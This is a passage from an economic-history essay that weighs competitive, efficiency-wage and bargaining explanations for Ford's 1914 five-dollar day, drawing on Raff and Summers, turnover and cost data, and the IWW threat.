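The relief rolls also suggest that workers were becoming easier to find. In the county that includes Detroit, the number of people granted poor relief rose from 5,266 in the year to June 1913 to 8,932 the next year. But Ford announced the five-dollar day halfway through that second year, and some of the people on relief may have been men who came to Detroit for a five-dollar job and did not get one. The number rose again to 19,085 the year after. Fisher recalled that 82,000 men had been out of work in the city at one time in the winter of 1914–15.

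The events after Ford announced the raise are much clearer. At ten o'clock on the night before the plan took effect, men began gathering outside the plant in a blizzard. The *New York Times*, which Raff and Summers quote, put the crowd at 12,000 by morning. The men tried to rush the plant, a riot followed, and the police turned a fire hose on them in near-zero weather. Many left to dry off or change clothes and then came back.

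One such crowd doesn't prove much, because any employer that advertises thousands of jobs at double pay in a slump will draw one. But demand for Ford jobs lasted. In April 1915 the company's lawyers reported that they had stopped two men who were charging applicants 50 cents or a dollar to write letters to Ford. By January 1916, when Detroit was booming, George Bundy, the employment manager, was receiving between two and three thousand written applications a day. He answered each with a postcard that said "we can offer you no encouragement". At the lower figure, Ford would have received 600,000 applications over 300 working days. Its workforce had averaged about 18,000 in 1915, and fewer than 3,000 men had left that year.

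Those applications overstate the number of men waiting. Writing a letter takes far less effort than waiting through a night in a blizzard, and some men must have written more than once. More convincing evidence comes from June 1917, when an employee of the Employers' Association was caught selling the cards that admitted men to jobs at Ford. A man who pays to get a job expects a rent, meaning that he expects to be better off in it than in the jobs he can get for nothing. In a competitive market for ordinary labour, jobs would offer no such rent, so nobody would buy the cards.

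Some applicants may have queued only because they did not know what the work was like. Winslow's ribbon sellers plainly did not know. But more than 50,000 men had left the plant in 1913 alone, so by 1916 many people in Detroit could describe the work. The men already employed there knew it best, and they had stopped leaving.

Some evidence counts against the competitive explanation that most applicants were not good enough and Ford raised pay to attract better men. The trade journalist O. J. Abell reported in January 1914 that the company did not wish to change its standard of labour. Raff cites an official survey from about that time which classed 72 per cent of Ford's jobs as clearly unskilled and only 2 per cent as clearly skilled. Two other journalists, Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote, wrote that the company preferred machine operators "who have nothing to unlearn". Skilled men also got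 a smaller percentage raise than unskilled men, although skilled workers are usually the hardest to replace.

The high pay nevertheless gave Ford a better choice of men. Bundy explained that if the foundry needed a core maker and a machinist turned up, the machinist would take the job because he would do anything to get in. The company recorded such men's real trades on cards, which it used when it later needed a machinist. Having skilled men in reserve without looking for them was useful, but it was hardly a reason to double the pay of 12,000 workers.

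### Did Detroit's employers restrain competition?

Bundy told the conference, "we do not employ men who are employed in other shops". Before hiring a man, Ford checked his last place of work. If he still had a job there, Ford took him only if his employer agreed, and otherwise sent him back. The card inviting an applicant to an interview told him not to leave his present job in order to come.

A company competing for scarce labour would recruit other firms' workers, since the men it most wants usually already have jobs. Ford had thousands of applicants a day, so it gave up little by leaving those workers alone. Under the rule, a man at another Detroit factory could not use an offer from Ford to get a raise, and he could move to Ford only by first quitting his job and joining the queue. His outside option was therefore worse than Ford's published pay suggested.

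Ford coordinated its hiring with other Detroit employers, as the historian Thomas Klug describes in the American Society of Employers' *A Look Back...The Labor Bureau of the Employers' Association of Detroit*. After Ford announced the five-dollar day in January 1914, other firms feared that it would unsettle the labour market. The Employers' Association mediated, and Ford agreed to take applicants only through the association's Labor Bureau. A man first filled in a brown card at Ford with details of himself and his previous work, then took it to the bureau for an interview. If the bureau approved him, Ford might send him a white card to present at the plant the next day. These were the cards on sale in 1917. In Klug's account, the system relieved pressure on Ford's employment office and curbed the rush of workers from member firms.

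Employers founded the association in December 1902, and by 1912 its bureau had more than 180,000 workers' names on file. One founder, Henry Leland, wanted members to know, before hiring a man, whether he was lazy, a drunkard or in a union. Trade unionists suspected a blacklist. Chester Culver, who managed the association from 1916 to 1952, denied that there had ever been one and described a "central personnel records file". With such records, employers had little need for a separate blacklist.

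Its members had also agreed on pay at least once. Klug's *A Look Back...The Early Days of the Employers' Association of Detroit* recounts that in May 1903, when companies were busy and workers hard to find, the brass manufacturers renewed an agreement with their unions that included a 5 per cent raise. By the autumn of 1904 business was slack. The manufacturers ended the agreement and, after several meetings, decided among themselves on a small wage cut. Adam Smith had described both how employers combine to hold wages down and how a shortage of workers breaks such combinations.

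By 1916 the city's personnel managers had an association. Fisher reported its "deliberate conclusion" that trying to hire men away from other companies was useless in times of expansion, and that members should train their own. Winslow said that such associations in general had made sure a manager could not "rob another employer of his people" in the busy season.

So the employers were restraining competition in some ways, and by 1916 they openly described this as good practice, but it is much harder to say how far they succeeded. The clearest statements of a no-hire policy date from two years after the raise, when Ford's offer had given other firms a new reason to want one. No such policy can have worked very well in 1913. Thousands of men were leaving Ford every month, and turnover rates of 200 per cent were common elsewhere in the city, so some firms must have been hiring men who had just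 left other jobs. The association also did not stop Ford, its most profitable member, from doubling its pay.

The restraints also suggest that competition affected wages. Employers would not have bothered to agree on whom to hire if rival offers made no difference to what they paid. Competition probably did push up wages in Detroit, but employers partly contained it, and Ford's raise to five dollars went well beyond what competition required.

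### Competing to keep workers

Even with a long line of applicants, Ford could have been competing for the workers it already employed. In 1913 it could evidently hire enough workers but could not keep them. If workers who knew the plant were worth more than newcomers, the applicants were a poor substitute for them, and any employer offering easier work could hire them away.

The terms of the five-dollar day were better suited to keeping workers than to recruiting them. From the autumn of 1914, new workers had to wait six months for their share of profits. An employer might well impose this wait to make workers stay, but would be unlikely to hold back most of the attraction when trying to recruit them. Lee's wage scale of October 1913 had already rewarded length of service.

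*The Origins of Fordism* takes the argument furthest, claiming that the company wanted to prevent departures that had not yet happened. This would explain why it raised pay in January 1914 even though departures had already fallen steeply by October 1913. The company may have been less concerned with current turnover than with what it expected once more men were working at the pace of the line. The argument is difficult to test because nobody can observe how many men would have left if the lines had spread and pay had stayed the same.

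Competition to keep workers still does not explain why Ford chose five dollars. To keep a worker, an employer has to beat rival offers, and by more if its own work is harder. Raff and Summers quote a journalist who thought Ford paid double what any other factory would pay for the same work. A wage of $3 or $3.50 might have kept most of the men whom other employers could tempt. Ford apparently did not try a wage in that range before going to five dollars.

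On this view, Ford also paid more than it needed to fill its jobs, because departures were expensive. That makes the raise an efficiency wage as much as a competitive one. The argument therefore depends on how much a departure cost. Most Ford jobs took between a few minutes and a week to learn, and a replacement was usually waiting outside. Training him cannot have cost much, so constant turnover must have damaged the work in some other way if stopping it was worth millions of dollars a year.

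## Higher pay as a way to get more work

Ford could fill its jobs at $2.34 a day, so if pay served only to attract workers, the company was wasting the extra $2.66. Efficiency-wage theorists argue that an employer can recover such money in four ways. Better-paid workers quit less often, which saves the cost of replacing them. Higher pay attracts more capable applicants, who would not leave their present jobs for less. Workers work harder when they have a good job to lose. And workers who think their employer is generous may do more than they have to.

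Raff and Summers made the main attempt to apply the theory to Ford in a 1987 paper in the *Journal of Labor Economics*. They concluded that productivity and profits rose significantly under the five-dollar day, but they were less sure why. In their 1986 draft, they wrote that the jobs were so simple that turnover was unlikely to be extremely costly or better applicants very important, and that foremen could probably see how hard the men were working. Their overall result therefore supports the theory better than it supports most of the theory's explanations for why higher pay helps a firm.

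### Did the company expect the raise to pay?

Henry Ford had heard the case for high wages by 1912. Percival Perry, who opened the company's first British plant, in Manchester, at first paid the going rate of about £1 10s a week. He found that a family needed £3 to live on, doubled all his workers' pay, and got much more work from them. Raff and Summers report that Perry explained this to Ford in some detail when Ford visited England that year.

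*My Life and Work*, the 1922 book that Samuel Crowther helped Ford write, says that the five-dollar day cut costs and that the later six-dollar day was cheaper still, because well-paid men have fewer worries outside work and so become steadily more efficient. But the book, published eight years after the raise, also calls it an act of social justice, done "for our own satisfaction of mind". In 1916, only two years after the raise, the personnel manager John Lee denied that the plan was a business expedient. He wrote that the company had been satisfied with the men's daily work and had not estimated how the plan might affect production.

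*Did Henry Ford Mean to Pay Efficiency Wages?* (Taylor 2003) accepts that the raise had largely the effects the theory predicts, but argues that Ford's main motive was the "high-wage doctrine", the belief that high wages create customers. The 1922 book contains this idea, but it does not work as a way for one company to make money. If all 12,500 men who could have shared the $10 million had bought a Model T in 1914, at $550, the company would have earned about $2.1 million at its recent profit margin of 31 per cent of sales, and most of the men would not have needed another car the next year.

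The other shareholders are a better guide than Henry Ford to what a profit-minded owner thought of the plan, because he held 58.5 per cent of the stock and could afford to indulge himself. Some of the minority shareholders were prepared to take him to court over his caprices, yet Raff and Summers found no evidence that any minority shareholder seriously objected to the plan, which might cost half the year's projected profit. They may have expected the plan to be profitable, or thought the company could afford it.

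### What a departure cost

To find out whether lower turnover could pay for the raise, Raff and Summers used a formula for the full daily cost of a worker:

$$C = w + (i+q)\,T$$

Here $w$ is the daily wage and $T$ is what the company spends on replacing a man who leaves, mainly on training. The chance that a man leaves on any given day is $q$, so $qT$ is the average daily loss per man from departures. The last term, $iT$, is the interest on the money spent on training him. At 6 per cent a year it comes to about half a cent a day, which is small enough to ignore.

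Raff studied employers' estimates of training costs and a 1917 survey of training times at Ford. He concluded that $30, a week's pay at the new rate, was between an accurate and a generous estimate of $T$. Turnover of 370 per cent, spread over 300 working days, makes $q$ about 1.23 per cent a day, so departures cost Ford 37 cents per worker per day in 1913. The raise could not have saved more than that on turnover, even if it had stopped every departure.

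It did not stop all of them, and the slump may have prevented half of those it seemed to stop. Allowing for this, Raff and Summers estimate that $q$ fell by 0.52 percentage points. Multiplied by $30, that is a saving of $0.16 a day, or 6 per cent of a $2.66 raise. When they used the monthly figures most favourable to the theory, the saving was still only 19 per cent of the raise.

At the 1916 conference whose proceedings the Bureau of Labor Statistics printed, the Detroit executive Boyd Fisher gave a higher estimate of the saving from lower turnover: at least $2.4 million, or 24 per cent of the bonus. He did not show his working, but he had counted 47,000 fewer hires, which works out to about $51 per hire avoided. Raff and Summers's 16 cents comes to only about $600,000 a year for 12,500 men. The estimates differ mostly because Fisher attributed the whole fall in turnover to the raise and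 assumed a higher cost for each departure.

Neither estimate comes near to covering the cost of the plan. Total departures fell by 43,940 between 1913 and 1914. Dividing the $10 million by that number shows how expensive each departure would have had to be for lower turnover to pay for everything:

| Fall in departures credited to the raise | Fewer departures a year | Break-even cost of a departure |
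|---|---|---|
| The whole fall from 1913 to 1914 | 43,940 | $228 |
| Half of it, with the slump causing the rest | 21,970 | $455 |
| Only the fall from October 1913 to March 1914 | about 4,100 | about $2,500 |

The last row applies if Lee's October reforms had already ended most of the turnover for good. But even $228 is more than any estimate the conference heard for an ordinary workman. R. C. Clothier, who ran the employment department of a Philadelphia publisher, gave a range of $25 to $200, including spoiled material, disruption to the department and the new man's low output in his first days. Fisher quoted one expert's minimum of $40 and another's figure of $200 for the most expensive cases. The only higher figure was the $1,000 that Deere & Co. thought it cost to break in a new foreman.

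Turnover at Ford may have done damage that was not included in such estimates. Most of those who left were "five-day men", who stopped coming to work without giving notice, so a department could not know each morning whether it would have too few men or too many. One departure might also lead several men to change jobs within the plant, and each would need training. Some men quarrelled with their foremen or damaged things before they left. *My Life and Work* says that a man could do acceptable work within two or three days but could do more after a year.

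All this suggests that $30 is too low, but $228 is harder to justify. At $228 each, the departures of 1913 would have cost Ford $11.5 million, more than the cost of paying every man the minimum rate for the year, which was about $9.6 million. Each man who left would have to have disrupted the work of many others. Fisher believed something similar. He thought the true saving was much larger than $2.4 million, because the company estimated that a steadier workforce had become 44 per cent more efficient. If so, most of the benefit came from the work of the men who stayed, and the other three mechanisms have to explain it.

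### Better applicants

An employer who cannot tell good applicants from bad ones may still attract more good ones by paying more. This mechanism fits Ford worst, because most of the company's jobs required little skill. Raff and Summers add that a company seeking talent would be unlikely to refuse to hire men from other cities, as Ford soon did. By 1922, according to *My Life and Work*, the employment office asked applicants about their age, family, eyesight, hearing and any previous work for Ford, but not about their work elsewhere.

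Ford might instead have raised pay to attract steadier men. The conditions for the five dollars favoured husbands and savers, who were probably less likely to leave. But most of the men who worked there in 1914 had been hired before the raise. Only about 6,500 left that year and the workforce hardly grew, so Ford must have hired a similar number. Those hired late in the year had little time to affect that year's output. Better recruits could have helped in later years, but they cannot explain much of an improvement that began within months of the raise.

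### The fear of losing a good job

The best-known efficiency-wage model concerns effort. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from an employer who cannot watch everyone all the time. If a worker could immediately find an equally good job, the threat of dismissal would give him no reason to work hard. For the threat to be effective, the employer has to pay him more than he could earn elsewhere.

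They work out how much more from what they call the no-shirking condition. A man who slacks saves effort worth $c$ a day to him in money, but each day there is a chance $d$ that a foreman catches him and he loses his job. He will work properly only if $d$ times what the job is worth to him is at least $c$. Compared with being unemployed, the job is worth $w - c - z$ a day, where $w$ is the wage and $z$ is what he would live on without work.

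He cannot count on that gain for ever. There is a chance $b$ each day that the job ends for some other reason, and a chance $a$ that an unemployed man finds work, after which having lost the old job no longer hurts. He also cares less about later days than about today, at a rate $r$. To get the total value of keeping the job, we therefore divide the daily gain by $a+b+r$. The condition becomes

$$d\;\frac{w-c-z}{a+b+r}\;\ge\; c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \;\ge\; z + c + \frac{c}{d}\,(a+b+r)$$

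The first two terms, $z + c$, are just enough to persuade him to take the job and do the work. The third is the premium that stops him from slacking.

Suppose a man without work can live on $1 a day and needs another 50 cents a day to make up for the effort of working properly. A slacker has a 5 per cent chance of being caught each day. An unemployed man has a 5 per cent chance of finding a job each day, so his search takes about twenty days, and 1 per cent of jobs end each day for other reasons. If we ignore $r$, the employer has to pay $2.10 a day to keep him from slacking. If foremen watch more closely and the chance of being caught rises to 20 per cent, $1.65 is enough. If the chance of being caught stays at 5 per cent but a slump lengthens the search for work to a hundred days, $1.70 is enough.

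When every employer pays the premium, no job pays better than another, but employers hire fewer people because the wage is higher. As the paper's title suggests, the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly to workers. The unemployed would work for less, but employers turn them down because workers hired at lower pay would have no reason not to slack.

Some of what happened at Ford fits this explanation. A man who lost a five-dollar job could expect to earn about half as much at his next one. The threat of dismissal remained, because in January 1914 the head office told its branches to keep nobody who had "proven inefficient" after a fair trial in more than one job. Discharges had almost ceased by 1915, as one would expect if the men now had too much to lose, although Lee's reforms would have reduced them anyway.

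The six-month wait for the full five dollars also fits the model. Economists who doubt the model ask why an employer should pay a premium when it could demand a deposit from each new worker or hold back part of his pay until he had proved himself. In various simplified cases, Akerlof and Katz found that paying a premium was cheaper for the firm than putting up with slack work early in a worker's career. Ford both paid a premium and made workers wait for the full amount. It could not have made the wait very long, because men would have suspected that it meant to dismiss them just before they qualified. Nevins, the company's historian, reports that some people feared this, though Ford did not do it.

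The model explains the size of the raise less well. A dismissed Ford man could find ordinary work at around $2.34 a day. If he found it at once, it was no easier than his work at Ford, and proper effort cost him as much as a dollar a day, the premium has to be at least $c(b+r)/d$. Even at the turnover rate of 1913, when few men expected to stay, a 5 per cent daily chance of catching a slacker makes the necessary premium about 25 cents. Ford's actual premium of $2.66 would be necessary only if a man could slack for more than 200 working days, on average, before anyone caught him.

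That is hard to believe at Ford. Anyone could see whether a man had come to work. From about 1913 the company timed the jobs and set a standard daily output for nearly all of them. On the lines, a man who fell behind held up the next one. If new machinery made slacking easier to see, Ford should have been able to pay a smaller premium. The model also implies that an employer can pay less as jobs become scarce, but Ford raised pay just as a slump was reaching Detroit.

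### One slow man on the line

Raff and Summers reply that slack work had come to cost the company much more. In the old shop, a fitter who took it easy delayed his own car. Once each operation fed the next, he could delay hundreds of men and leave a lot of machinery idle. The company seems to have worried about this, since it greatly increased the number of supervisors relative to workers between 1913 and 1915. If high pay had simply been a substitute for supervision, the company should have needed fewer supervisors. Shapiro and Stiglitz likewise expect an employer to pay more where poor work does more damage.

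This gave Ford a good reason to pay whatever premium would stop its men slacking, when another employer might have tolerated some slacking. It does not make the necessary premium larger, because $w$ in the condition above depends on how burdensome the effort is for the worker and how soon he would get caught, not on the employer's losses. Those losses would raise the wage if the company responded to them by demanding harder work, which raises $c$.

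Ford did demand harder work. William Klann, a production foreman, recalled that managers told the foremen they wanted twice as much work because the men were getting twice the wages. On the assembly lines, he said, "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." Because the machinery set the pace, the company could get this extra work without having to detect slackers. But it needed men who would keep up and come back the next day, and tens of thousands had quit in 1913.

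Foremen would also have found it harder to deal with a group that agreed to work slowly than with one slow man. A man who works slowly along with everyone around him has little reason to fear being singled out for dismissal. In a 1931 study, Stanley Mathewson found that car workers could collude to limit output even in highly routine jobs. Henry Ford had long complained about such "soldiering", and called it the source of more than half the trouble in the world. An employer who pays more to prevent these group slowdowns is dealing with a collective threat, which the Shapiro and Stiglitz model leaves out.

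### A fair day's work

The fourth mechanism is an exchange of gifts, which does not depend on fear. Akerlof (1982) argues that workers' effort depends on what their group regards as a fair day's work, and that an employer may pay above the market rate to raise that standard. His example is a small group of young women who recorded payments at an American utility company. They exceeded the company's minimum by 15 per cent on average, although most neither wanted nor expected promotion. Akerlof saw their extra work as a gift to the firm in return for higher pay than it had to offer.

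Ford's men had reasons to feel grateful. Many were recent immigrants with few prospects, and five dollars a day gave them some standing in their neighbourhoods. Nevins writes that they wore their numbered company badges to dances. Lee maintained that the men had increased output of their own accord, and that many of the methods that later saved time came from ordinary workers.

But the company attached conditions to the extra pay, sent investigators to the men's homes and set an output for each job, rather than relying on gratitude. *My Life and Work* states that if Ford had simply put the extra money in the pay envelopes, the men might have treated it as "easy money" and standards of work would very likely have broken down. The home visits might well have made the men less inclined to see the raise as a gift and return it with harder work.

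Gratitude may also wear off. *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work* (2006) describes two field experiments in which researchers hired people to enter data for a university library or raise money door to door, and paid some of them more than promised. The workers who got the extra money worked considerably harder for the first few hours, but then the difference disappeared. A man whose income has just doubled may stay grateful longer than a student with an unexpected bonus, but the gains at Ford had to last for years to pay for the plan.

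### What happened to output and costs

Output per worker rose. The trade journalist O. J. Abell calculated from Henry Ford's testimony that the company made 15 per cent more cars a day in 1914 than in 1913 with 14 per cent fewer workers. That is about a third more per man, and about 50 per cent more per hour, because the working day had also fallen from nine hours to eight. Lee's calculation, which Nevins reports, gives a similar result. He found that the plan had raised wages by 105 per cent but labour costs by only 35 per cent, which implies about 52 per cent more output for each unit of labour.

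Raff and Summers also ran regressions on data from the company's archive to compare output per hour after January 1914 with the level predicted by the earlier trend and the time of year. The estimated gain ranged from 0.41 log points, for all workers over 1914 and 1915, to 0.66, for production workers in 1914 alone. That is a gain of 51 to 93 per cent. Raff and Summers describe it as 40 to 70 per cent, but log points understate large percentage increases. The estimates are imprecise. For the smallest, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 109 per cent.

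The annual production figures are hard to use because the sources disagree about the dates. Raff and Summers give 248,307 cars for 1913. *My Life and Work* gives the same number for 1913–14, a business year that included the first months of the five-dollar day, and 168,220 for the year before. If the book is right, production rose by 48 per cent while the workforce shrank, which is hard to reconcile with the 15 per cent in Henry Ford's testimony.

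The company's cost books for the Model T chassis are more detailed. The totals and the final column below are calculated from the figures that Raff and Summers copied out:

| Month | Materials | Labour | Overhead | Total | Overhead ÷ labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1913 | $122.23 | $17.03 | $22.66 | $161.92 | 1.33 |
| March 1914 | $105.07 | $23.54 | $31.40 | $160.01 | 1.33 |
| June 1914 | $106.29 | $26.18 | $34.94 | $167.41 | 1.33 |
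| September 1914 | $94.69 | $25.86 | $34.54 | $155.09 | 1.34 |
| December 1914 | $99.28 | $24.39 | $32.52 | $156.19 | 1.33 |

The total cost fell by almost $6 in a year when pay doubled, but the whole saving came from materials. Raff and Summers treat the fall as confirmation that productivity had risen. The men were producing much more for each hour they worked, but not enough to make up for their higher pay, so labour cost per chassis rose by 43 per cent. It was highest in June and then declined a little, so the journalists Horace Arnold and Fay Faurote exaggerated when they wrote that Ford's labour costs had fallen markedly every day since the change.

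In every month the overhead column is about one and a third times the labour cost, so the accountants almost certainly added a fixed proportion of wages rather than measuring overhead separately for the chassis. When wages went up, recorded overhead went up with them, whatever the company was actually spending on buildings, power and supervisors. The true fall in the cost of a chassis may therefore have been larger or smaller than $6.

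Profits kept growing, from $27.1 million in 1913 to $31.8 million in 1914 and $40.3 million in 1915, even though the company cut the price of the car each year. The forecast for 1914 had been about $20 million. The raise did not ruin Ford, though some employers had thought it would. But profits had doubled in 1913, before the raise, and grew by only 17 per cent in 1914. To know whether the five-dollar day raised profits, we would need to know what Ford would have earned in 1914 if it had kept paying $2.34 a day.

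### How much of the gain came from the raise?

Ford was changing its methods throughout this period. The regressions allow for steady technical progress but not for a sudden burst, and the company was extending its new assembly lines in the same months that the raise took effect. A. W. Shaw Company's *Labor*, a handbook for factory managers, credits the moving line with the best-known saving, about 11 hours in assembling each chassis. But that was only about 7 per cent of the labour that went into a car. To explain a gain of 50 per cent or so, new methods would also have had to save a great deal of time in making the parts.

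They probably did save a lot, but Lee's figures for individual departments suggest how much the men's own pace could have mattered. A team that used to assemble 750 radiator cores in nine hours now assembled 1,300 in eight, nearly twice as many per hour. In another department, 60 men made 1,200 petrol tanks in eight hours, where 65 men had made 800 in nine. Lee did not say whether these departments had new equipment. He did say that the layout of the motor department was practically unchanged, but his figures for it cannot be right as printed, because they put output at 7,200 motors a day, about four times as many as the company needed for its cars.

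Ford was starting to make parts it had previously bought, which biases the estimates the other way. Each car contained more work by Ford's own men, so the number of cars per worker understates the growth in their output. The change also makes the rise in labour cost per chassis look worse than it was, since some of that labour replaced purchases. It helps to explain why materials cost less, but cheaper steel or better deals with suppliers could also have reduced that cost, and neither would have had anything to do with wages.

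Even with better records, it may be impossible to divide the gain between the machinery and the raise, because a faster line produces nothing extra if the men walk out, and old equipment limits what willing men can produce. Raff and Summers argue that the two changes complemented each other, and that the raise let Ford get the full commercial value of its new methods. On this view, Ford would have lost a large part of the gain if it had made only one of the changes.

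### A profitable raise and the most profitable raise

At a price of $550 and a profit of 31 per cent of sales, Ford earned about $170 on each car. It could therefore have recovered the plan's $10 million by selling about 59,000 extra cars, or 24 per cent more than the 248,307 it was making. The true number was probably lower, because Ford was already paying for the men and machines and each extra car would have cost little more than its materials. If the raise caused even half of a 50 per cent rise in output per hour, and Ford could sell the extra cars without cutting the price much further, the company made money on the plan.

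That is the best argument for the efficiency-wage account, and I would not dismiss the account just because each of its mechanisms looks weak on its own. The mechanisms could have worked together. Men might have kept up with a faster line because they stayed longer, feared dismissal and felt better about the company.

But an employer who raises pay to increase profits should stop when another few cents would cost at least as much as they bring in. The owner of the made-up workshop earned $25 at a wage of $2.50 and $27 at $3. If a wage of $2.75 had been enough to bring the shop's takings to $55.50, he would have kept $28, and the raise to $3, though profitable, would have been too large.

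Something similar may be true of Ford. In the simplest version of the theory, labour is cheapest at the wage where 1 per cent more pay brings exactly 1 per cent more work. Ford's hourly pay rose by 140 per cent, or 0.88 log points, and output per hour rose by between 0.41 and 0.66 log points. Each additional 1 per cent of pay therefore brought only about half to three quarters of 1 per cent more output, even if none of the gain came from the new machinery. An employer with expensive machines to keep busy should pay somewhat more than the wage at which labour is cheapest. Whether Ford should have paid as much as five dollars depends on how much less work it would have got for $3 or $3.50, which the company never found out. If one of those wages would have kept the lines running almost as well, the rest of the raise was a transfer from the shareholders to the workers.

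## Bargaining and social pressure

Owners rarely give up money they could keep, so if part of the five dollars was a transfer from Ford's shareholders to its workers, something must have made the company pay it. A union might have demanded the money and threatened a strike. Men without a union might have slowed or stopped work on their own, or the company might have feared they would. Or public opinion, politics and Henry Ford's sense of fairness might have made the old pay hard to defend. Ford did not bargain with a union until 1941, so organised bargaining could have affected pay in 1914 only if the company wanted to prevent it.

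### Dividing the surplus

Economists often describe bargaining over pay with the formula

$$w = b + \beta\,(y-b)$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $b$ is the worker's outside option and $y$ is output per worker, net of the cost of materials and capital. The job produces a surplus of $y-b$, which both sides lose if they fail to agree. The workers' share of this surplus, $\beta$, ranges from 0, where they get only their outside option, to 1, where they get the whole surplus. The share depends largely on which side can hold out longer in a stoppage. It is higher when idle machines cost the owner a lot, and lower when strikers have no savings or the owner can easily replace them.

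The made-up workshop earned $50 a day with ten workers, and its owner needed $15 of that to keep his capital in the business. That leaves $3.50 a worker. Since each worker could get $2 elsewhere, the surplus is $1.50 a worker, and a wage of $2.50 gives the worker a third of it. If the owner has already bought machines that he cannot sell or use for anything else, he would keep them running for a while even if they earned him nothing, so the workers can bargain over the $15 too. Then $y$ rises from $3.50 to $5, and the same one-third share gives a wage of $3.

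These figures use the average product because the ten workers bargaining together can withhold the whole output. A worker who bargains alone can withhold only his marginal product of $3.

Ford expected the plan to cost $10 million in a year when it forecast a profit of $20 million. If about 12,500 men worked 300 days, the forecast profit came to $5.33 per man per day. Take the old minimum of $2.34 as the outside option, and $y$ is $7.67. A half share gives

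$$w = 2.34 + 0.5 \times 5.33 \approx 5.00$$

The result depends on what counts as the surplus. Ford earned $27 million in 1913 and was still growing, so the $20 million may have been what the company expected to have left after paying for the plan. Owners also need some return on their capital, which was about $30 million in September 1913.

| What the two sides divided | Surplus | Workers' share if they got $10 million |
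|---|---|---|
| The forecast profit | $20 million | 50% |
| The forecast profit, less a 10% return on capital | $17 million | 59% |
| The forecast profit, if it already allowed for the plan | $30 million | 33% |
| The profit Ford actually made in 1914, plus the cost of the plan | $41.8 million | 24% |

Any wage between $b$ and $y$ implies some value of $\beta$, so this arithmetic does not show that anyone bargained. In 1913 Ford was making about $2,000 a worker and paying unskilled workers roughly what other Detroit employers paid, so these workers' share of the surplus was close to zero. The slump was making their outside options worse. Bargaining can explain the raise only if the workers' power, or the company's estimate of it, rose sharply in a short time.

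High profits and high pay can also occur together in a competitive market. When demand for an industry's products jumps, its firms make more money and bid against one another for workers, and pay stays up until more workers arrive. Blanchflower, Oswald and Sanfey therefore argue in *Wages, Profits, and Rent-Sharing* (1996) that only a long-run link between pay and profits would cast doubt on the competitive theory. But Ford's case does not look like an industry-wide boom. Raff found no sign of widespread wage increases among Detroit's car makers until First World War orders arrived.

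### Paying workers not to organise

An employer may have to share its surplus with workers even if they have no union. *Wages, Employment and the Threat of Collective Action by Workers* (Dickens, 1986) models a firm that wants to avoid collective bargaining. It must set pay and employment so that no large enough group of its workers could do better by organising and negotiating a deal.

Suppose a union could win the workshop's ten workers $3 a day, but organising would cost each of them the equivalent of 20 cents a day in dues, pay lost during strikes and the risk of dismissal. If the owner pays $2.80, they have nothing to gain from a union, and he pays less than the union would have won. If he instead dismisses anyone who talks to an organiser, and the added risk raises the cost of organising to 50 cents, he can go back to paying $2.50. An employer can therefore fight a union with good pay,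 harsh treatment of organisers, or both.

When the threat that workers will organise pushes pay above the lowest wage they would accept, more people want jobs than the firm will hire. In Dickens's model the unemployed cannot bid the wage down, because workers hired for less would have a reason to organise. The lines outside Ford's gate fit this model as well as they fit efficiency wages.

The model simplifies later American labour law, under which a majority of workers could oblige an employer to bargain. No such law protected Ford's men in 1914, so the company could have refused to deal with a union however many of its men joined. The threat to Ford must have been the damage the men could do to production.

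### Raff's case for a collective threat

Raff's 1988 argument centres on that damage. He agreed that the new wage was well above what the men could earn elsewhere, but rejected the usual efficiency-wage explanations. He thought the jobs were too simple, and slack work probably too easy to see, for any of those explanations to justify doubling pay.

He then asks what had changed at Ford but not at other firms. The company had filled its plant with machines built to make only Model T parts. The most famous drilled 45 holes in four sides of an engine block at once, and nobody could adjust it to drill them anywhere else. Such a machine was extremely productive while workers kept it supplied, but worth little otherwise. Each operation also fed the next, so a small group of workers could hold up many others. The new methods created large profits but also made them easier for workers to interrupt.

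The third part of the argument concerns what people at Ford believed. Managers worried about men who deliberately held back their work, and one of Henry Ford's aides recalled Ford saying that the company had raised pay to beat the Wobblies, members of the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), a radical union that recruited unskilled workers as well as craftsmen. Raff concludes that Ford shared its rents because it feared collective action. He writes that the new technology combined with these beliefs, "not the money", made the episode a watershed.

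The pattern of the raises gives him some support. Most mechanics and sub-foremen already earned between $4.32 and $5.85 a day, so five dollars was a much larger raise for the unskilled majority, whose cooperation the new system needed. An employer trying to keep workers with scarce skills would have given the mechanics more. The pattern also fits an owner who simply wanted to help his poorest workers.

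The division of labour that made a stoppage expensive also made the men easy to replace, which weakens the argument. Ford had lost more than 7,000 workers in March 1913 alone and kept the plant running. If all the men had walked out, the company could have hired replacements from the line at the gate and trained most of them within a week. A skilled toolmaker at an old-fashioned factory could do less damage by stopping work, but he would have been much harder to replace.

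A slowdown would have been harder to defeat than a strike, because new men would soon have learned from the others how fast to work. Raff's case is therefore stronger if the threat was a slowdown rather than a strike.

### One set of records, two readings

Raff and Summers had used many of the same facts two years earlier to support efficiency wages. According to both works, Ford paid more than it needed to fill its jobs, savings on turnover covered only a small part of the cost, and the men worked harder afterwards. The disagreement is mainly about what counts as an efficiency wage.

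In the usual efficiency wage theory, an employer knows how each worker will respond to a given wage and picks the most profitable one, and the workers do not coordinate. Raff and Summers count the increase in output as evidence for the theory, whatever caused it. But they also write of "buying the peace" and suggest that the company may have been tacitly bargaining with its workers, who could hurt it more easily as a large group than individually. Raff's later paper builds on that suggestion and reserves the term "efficiency wage" for theories in which workers respond one by one.

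Ford's managers could see the turnover of 1913 as a problem in itself, which meant they had to make each man want to stay, or as a symptom of anger, which made the men still in the plant more dangerous than those who had left. Raff and Summers thought the personnel manager John Lee's report on the causes of unrest fit either reading. They also quote the labour economist John Commons, who described workers like these as conducting a "continuous unorganized strike".

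Both accounts predict higher output and a queue for jobs, so more statistics on these would not have shown which is right. The better test is whether Ford had reason to fear collective action in January 1914.

### The Wobblies in Detroit

The IWW looked formidable early in 1913. It had won a large textile strike in Lawrence, Massachusetts, the year before. In February thousands of silk weavers in Paterson, New Jersey, struck against wage cuts and machines that took the skill out of their work, as Mulcahey and Hermida recount in their chronology of the union's campaigns. The strikes of 1913 also reached Firestone, which supplied Ford with tyres, as Roe (2021) notes in *Dodge v. Ford*, a study of a later lawsuit against Ford.

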